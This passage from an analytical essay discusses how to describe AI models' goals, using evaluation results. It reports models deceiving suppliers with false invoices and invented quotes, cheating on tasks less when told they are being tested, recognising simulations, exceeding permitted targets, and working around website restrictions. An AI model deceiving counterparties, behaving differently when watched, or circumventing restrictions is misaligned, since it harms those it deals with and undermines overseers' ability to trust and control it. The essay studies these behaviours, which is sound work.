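Someone could also object that the model is only playing a part. The prompt gives it a name and a job, and its training text is full of stories about ruthless businessmen. But Qwen actually sent people false invoices, which an actor playing a swindler doesn't do, and the recipients had the same problem whether the sender was a swindler or a model playing one. Whether the model is role-playing matters more for predicting what it will do next. If the conduct belongs to the character, making Charles Paxton a scrupulous Quaker grocer should stop the lies, even if his instructions still tell him to maximise profit.

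A model may also behave differently because it thinks the business isn't real. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the vending simulation and recalled details of the paper that described it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It was partly right, because the designers had included unreliable suppliers and demands for refunds. Fable 5.2 came 12th. It haggled weakly and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices.

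If a model believes that its suppliers are imaginary, its lies to them are weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs responded that nobody has established that models can tell a test from reality as reliably as people can tell a video game from real life. It is also risky to infer from good test results that a model will be honest elsewhere. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models, and five days later Andon Labs described Opus 5 breaking agreements and misleading suppliers.

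Anthropic has tried to measure how much this awareness matters. It used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases in which Claude privately treated a situation as a test and let that influence a significant choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found this in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the awareness made Claude behave better or worse, or by how much.

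An AI that runs a business may not keep its profit goal after the test ends and a new conversation begins, whereas a company that pursues profit one day will almost certainly pursue it the next. A goal that lasts one simulated year is still enough to cause some kinds of harm, such as the harm to those who traded with Opus 5 in the simulation.

### One risk in four forms

Someone who dislikes saying that a program wants things can describe the same risk in other words. The table gives four descriptions of the discovery that a model invents quotes to get a lower price, and shows what each implies will happen when the setting changes. The mechanism and the training history are guesses, and the figure of 30 in 100 is made up.

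| Form | The risk | If suppliers' prices are fixed | If a customer asks for a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The model wants a high balance and will mislead people to get it. | It should stop inventing quotes, because they gain nothing. | It may mislead the customer or refuse to pay. |
| Mechanism | When the model drafts a haggling email, an internal process turns its target price into a rival's quote. | It will go on inventing quotes if the email still sets off the process. | No prediction, unless the same process is involved. |
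| Training history | In training, the model scored higher when it haggled successfully, and false quotes helped. | The habit may continue, especially if prices in training were rarely fixed. | It may mislead the customer if training rewarded something similar. |
| Frequency | The model invented a quote in 30 of 100 negotiations. | No prediction. | No prediction. |

The goal sentence makes the most definite predictions about new settings, so it is the easiest to prove wrong. It predicted Opus 5.5's treatment of customers well, since the model lied to suppliers and also refused customers refunds. It predicted the model's treatment of rivals poorly, because a model that would mislead anyone for a higher balance should have taken at least one of about thirty chances to collude, and Opus 5.5 took none.

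A detailed and correct account of the mechanism would be better than the other accounts, because it would cover the cases where the goal sentence fails and might show engineers which part to change. But a model's internal workings are hard to interpret, and an engineer who identified one process behind false quotes would still need to find out whether a different process handled refunds. No one has found a mechanism as simple as the one behind Friedman's leaves that explains how a model haggles, restocks and sets up a wholesale business.

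Explaining a model's behaviour by its training is most useful to people who can change that training. Anthropic explained the discounts in Project Vend this way, which suggests training a shopkeeper differently from an assistant as a remedy. The explanation also predicts other soft-hearted behaviour, such as accepting a customer's excuse for not paying. Outsiders can seldom check such explanations, because developers rarely publish enough detail about how they train their models.

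A bare frequency is the easiest claim about a model's behaviour to verify and the hardest to dispute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the company's test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the targets it had permission to act on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time when it ran without the safeguards of the public product, and GPT-6 Astra never did. These numbers are a good reason to prefer Astra for tasks like those in the test, but they don't explain why Sol overstepped, so they are little help with other kinds of task.

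A small change in the setting can also sharply change how often a model does something. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative.

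Someone who knew only the 34 per cent figure would not have expected that drop. A goal could explain it, since a system that wanted to look good to its examiners would cheat less once it knew what they were measuring. A simpler explanation is that the extra sentence may just have reminded the model of the rules. Researchers could test between the two explanations by adding that nobody would look at the results. A model that wanted to look good should then cheat more, while one that only needed reminding should stay honest.

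Developers' reports often mix these forms. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, and that in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. "Worked around" implies that the restriction was an obstacle to something Claude was trying to finish, without attributing a feeling or even a wish to Claude. It also suggests that if an engineer blocks one route and leaves the task in place, Claude may look for another.

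A stream also flows around a rock without wanting to reach the sea. By Bennett's test, whether Claude differs from the stream depends on how varied Claude's detours were. If Claude had only repeated each blocked request until it went through, an engineer could describe those detours with one rule, without mentioning goals.

"In most cases" is a frequency among the incidents that Anthropic found, all of which had already gone wrong, so it doesn't mean that Claude ignores most of the restrictions it meets. To work out how often Claude ignores restrictions, an investigator would also have to count the times it met one and stopped.
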